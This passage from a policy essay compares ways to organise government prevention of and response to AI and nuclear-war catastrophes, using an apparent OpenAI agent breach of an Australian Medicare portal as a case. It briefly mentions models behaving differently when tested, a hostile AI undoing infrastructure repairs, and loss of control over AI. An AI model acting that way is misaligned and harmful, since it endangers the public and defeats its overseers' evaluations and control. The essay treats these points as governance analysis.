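The US task force's planned reporting system might have alerted the US government sooner. But US officials would then have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government, possibly while the company was still investigating. Countries without large AI companies depend on a foreign company or government to tell them what happened.

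Services Australia could decide and act without much help. Its cybersecurity staff were already fixing the system on September 14 and confirmed the vulnerability the next day, before the prime minister's office knew anything. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The last nine days probably made little difference for this one portal.

*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. An agency fixing its own website has no particular reason to think about other agencies' sites, but a central cyber office could have warned every department on the first day. Australia's equivalent of FEMA would have had little to do, because nobody was hurt and nothing stopped working.

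Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The government has since set up a task force and ordered a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. In a catastrophe, messages would have to pass along the whole chain within hours. An agent shutting down hospitals would be noticed sooner than one quietly reading files, but officials would still need the company to explain what it was and how to stop it.

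### Who would decide after a nuclear war abroad?

Suppose two countries in Asia fight a nuclear war, and shipments of food and fuel to an island country stop. The hard part would be deciding who gets the remaining fuel. A better reporting system would add little, because everyone would hear about the war within hours.

Delaying that decision would use up fuel needed later. If the country has 60 days of diesel at normal use, rationing that cuts consumption by three-quarters would make it last 240 days. If ministers spend the first 20 days arguing over which department is in charge while normal use continues, 40 days' supply is left to ration, and the diesel runs out after 180 days. Each day of argument shortens the supply by three days, and the lost days could include the harvest.

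| Design | What it could do | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| All-hazards agency | Deliver food, support local officials, run a command post | Control over trade, farming and fuel companies |
| Coordinating office | Get ministers to agree on who receives fuel first | Trucks, stocks and technical staff |
| Nuclear specialists | Predict fallout and check food for radiation | Authority over shipping or supermarkets |
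| Advisory panel | Recommend larger reserves years earlier | A role once the war has begun |

Only elected leaders have the legitimacy to decide that diesel should go to tractors instead of private cars. A coordinating office is well placed to prepare that decision for them, and this works best if the law already sets out what they can do. In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations to protect supplies of food and fuel. The act's definition of an emergency covers serious disruption of those supplies, so ministers could use these powers even if the cause were a war on another continent.

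After a nuclear war, fuel companies, farmers, ports and supermarkets would do most of the work of supplying food and fuel. The officials who know how to reach them might work in energy or agriculture departments and have no connection to nuclear policy. A government that left nuclear risk entirely to nuclear specialists could prepare well for fallout but fail to plan for diesel supplies.

### The case for specialists

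An experienced emergency manager can learn to run an evacuation for almost any hazard, but can't tell from test results whether an AI model could break into a power company's computers. That work needs specialists who can design the tests, notice when a model is behaving differently because it is being tested, and argue with the AI developer's engineers about what the results mean. A general agency that hired a few such specialists might struggle to keep them, since they would have few colleagues to learn from and little chance of promotion.

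Regulation increases the need for specialists. A regulator that orders a company to delay a product worth billions of dollars will probably have to defend the order in court, where vague concerns won't be enough. It needs rules that engineers can follow and inspectors who can prove a violation.

But expertise alone doesn't give a body power, as the British and American AI institutes show. A body that needs a company's permission to see its models may also hesitate to publish a harsh finding, for fear of losing access to the next model. So the argument supports specialist bodies with legal powers more strongly than it supports these institutes.

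Specialists can also share a blind spot. British health officials knew a great deal about pandemics but planned mainly for influenza, and a nuclear agency or AI institute could make a similar mistake about its own subject. An outside panel with access to the evidence could challenge the specialists. Members of a panel on nuclear risk would need security clearances, which would make it harder to recruit people with no ties to the government.

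### The case for a central office

Specialist bodies can miss dangers that span their fields, such as the use of AI in missile warning. An AI institute might test whether a commercial model helps users carry out cyberattacks, a nuclear agency might check that the warheads are safe, and the military might test whether the model sorts satellite data fast enough. None of them would have tested how often the model mistakes a harmless rocket launch for an attack.

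A central office could assign that question to someone. It could also settle disputes between departments, which specialists of equal rank can't do for one another, and update its assessment of AI between the 2022 Act's reports, which come every ten years.

However, the central office would notice the missing test only if someone on its staff understood both AI and nuclear warning systems. A small joint team from the military, the nuclear agency and the AI institute might do better, and wouldn't require a new office. Leaders also pull central offices into whatever is urgent. A Chief Resilience Officer on the National Security Council staff could spend months on a hurricane or a war and have little time for warning systems that seem to be working.

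An official who works for the president would also be badly placed to tell Congress that the president's own policy had raised the risk of nuclear war. This is the best argument for adding an independent panel, even one whose only power is to publish.

### Specialist prevention with shared response

The most promising combination gives prevention to specialists and response to a general emergency agency, because people need many of the same supplies and skills after any disaster. A small central office with a legal basis would decide who leads, and an outside panel would check the work. For AI, the specialists would need the right to inspect companies and receive incident reports. Diplomats and military commanders would remain responsible for most nuclear war prevention.

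This is most likely to fail at the handovers. Suppose a warning must pass from a company to an AI institute, then to a central office, then to the affected department, and then to the people who run its computers. If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, the warning gets through only about 66% of the time. If the company instead reports to one round-the-clock desk that alerts everyone at once, there are only two steps, and the warning gets through about 81% of the time. The desk would need a backup, because every warning would depend on it.

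Prevention and response also overlap more in an AI emergency than in most disasters. After an earthquake, seismologists can advise from a distance while relief workers dig. A hostile AI system might still be attacking while relief workers try to restore power, and it could undo their repairs. The people who understand the system would have to work in the same command post as the relief workers, and both groups should practice this beforehand.

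Secrecy could also separate specialists from emergency planners. Before Hurricane Andrew, FEMA kept its best communications equipment in a secretive nuclear division, and specialists today could be as reluctant to share what they know. Somebody with access to the secrets has to be responsible for telling emergency planners how long the power might be out and which systems they can trust, which can be done without showing them warhead designs or a model's code.

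Finally, governments could fund specialist institutes and neglect emergency reserves, or the reverse. A country with an excellent AI institute might let its fuel reserves run down because no AI emergency had ever required them. Another might decide that it had enough food and fuel stored to do without an AI institute, although those supplies can't prevent a loss of control over AI.
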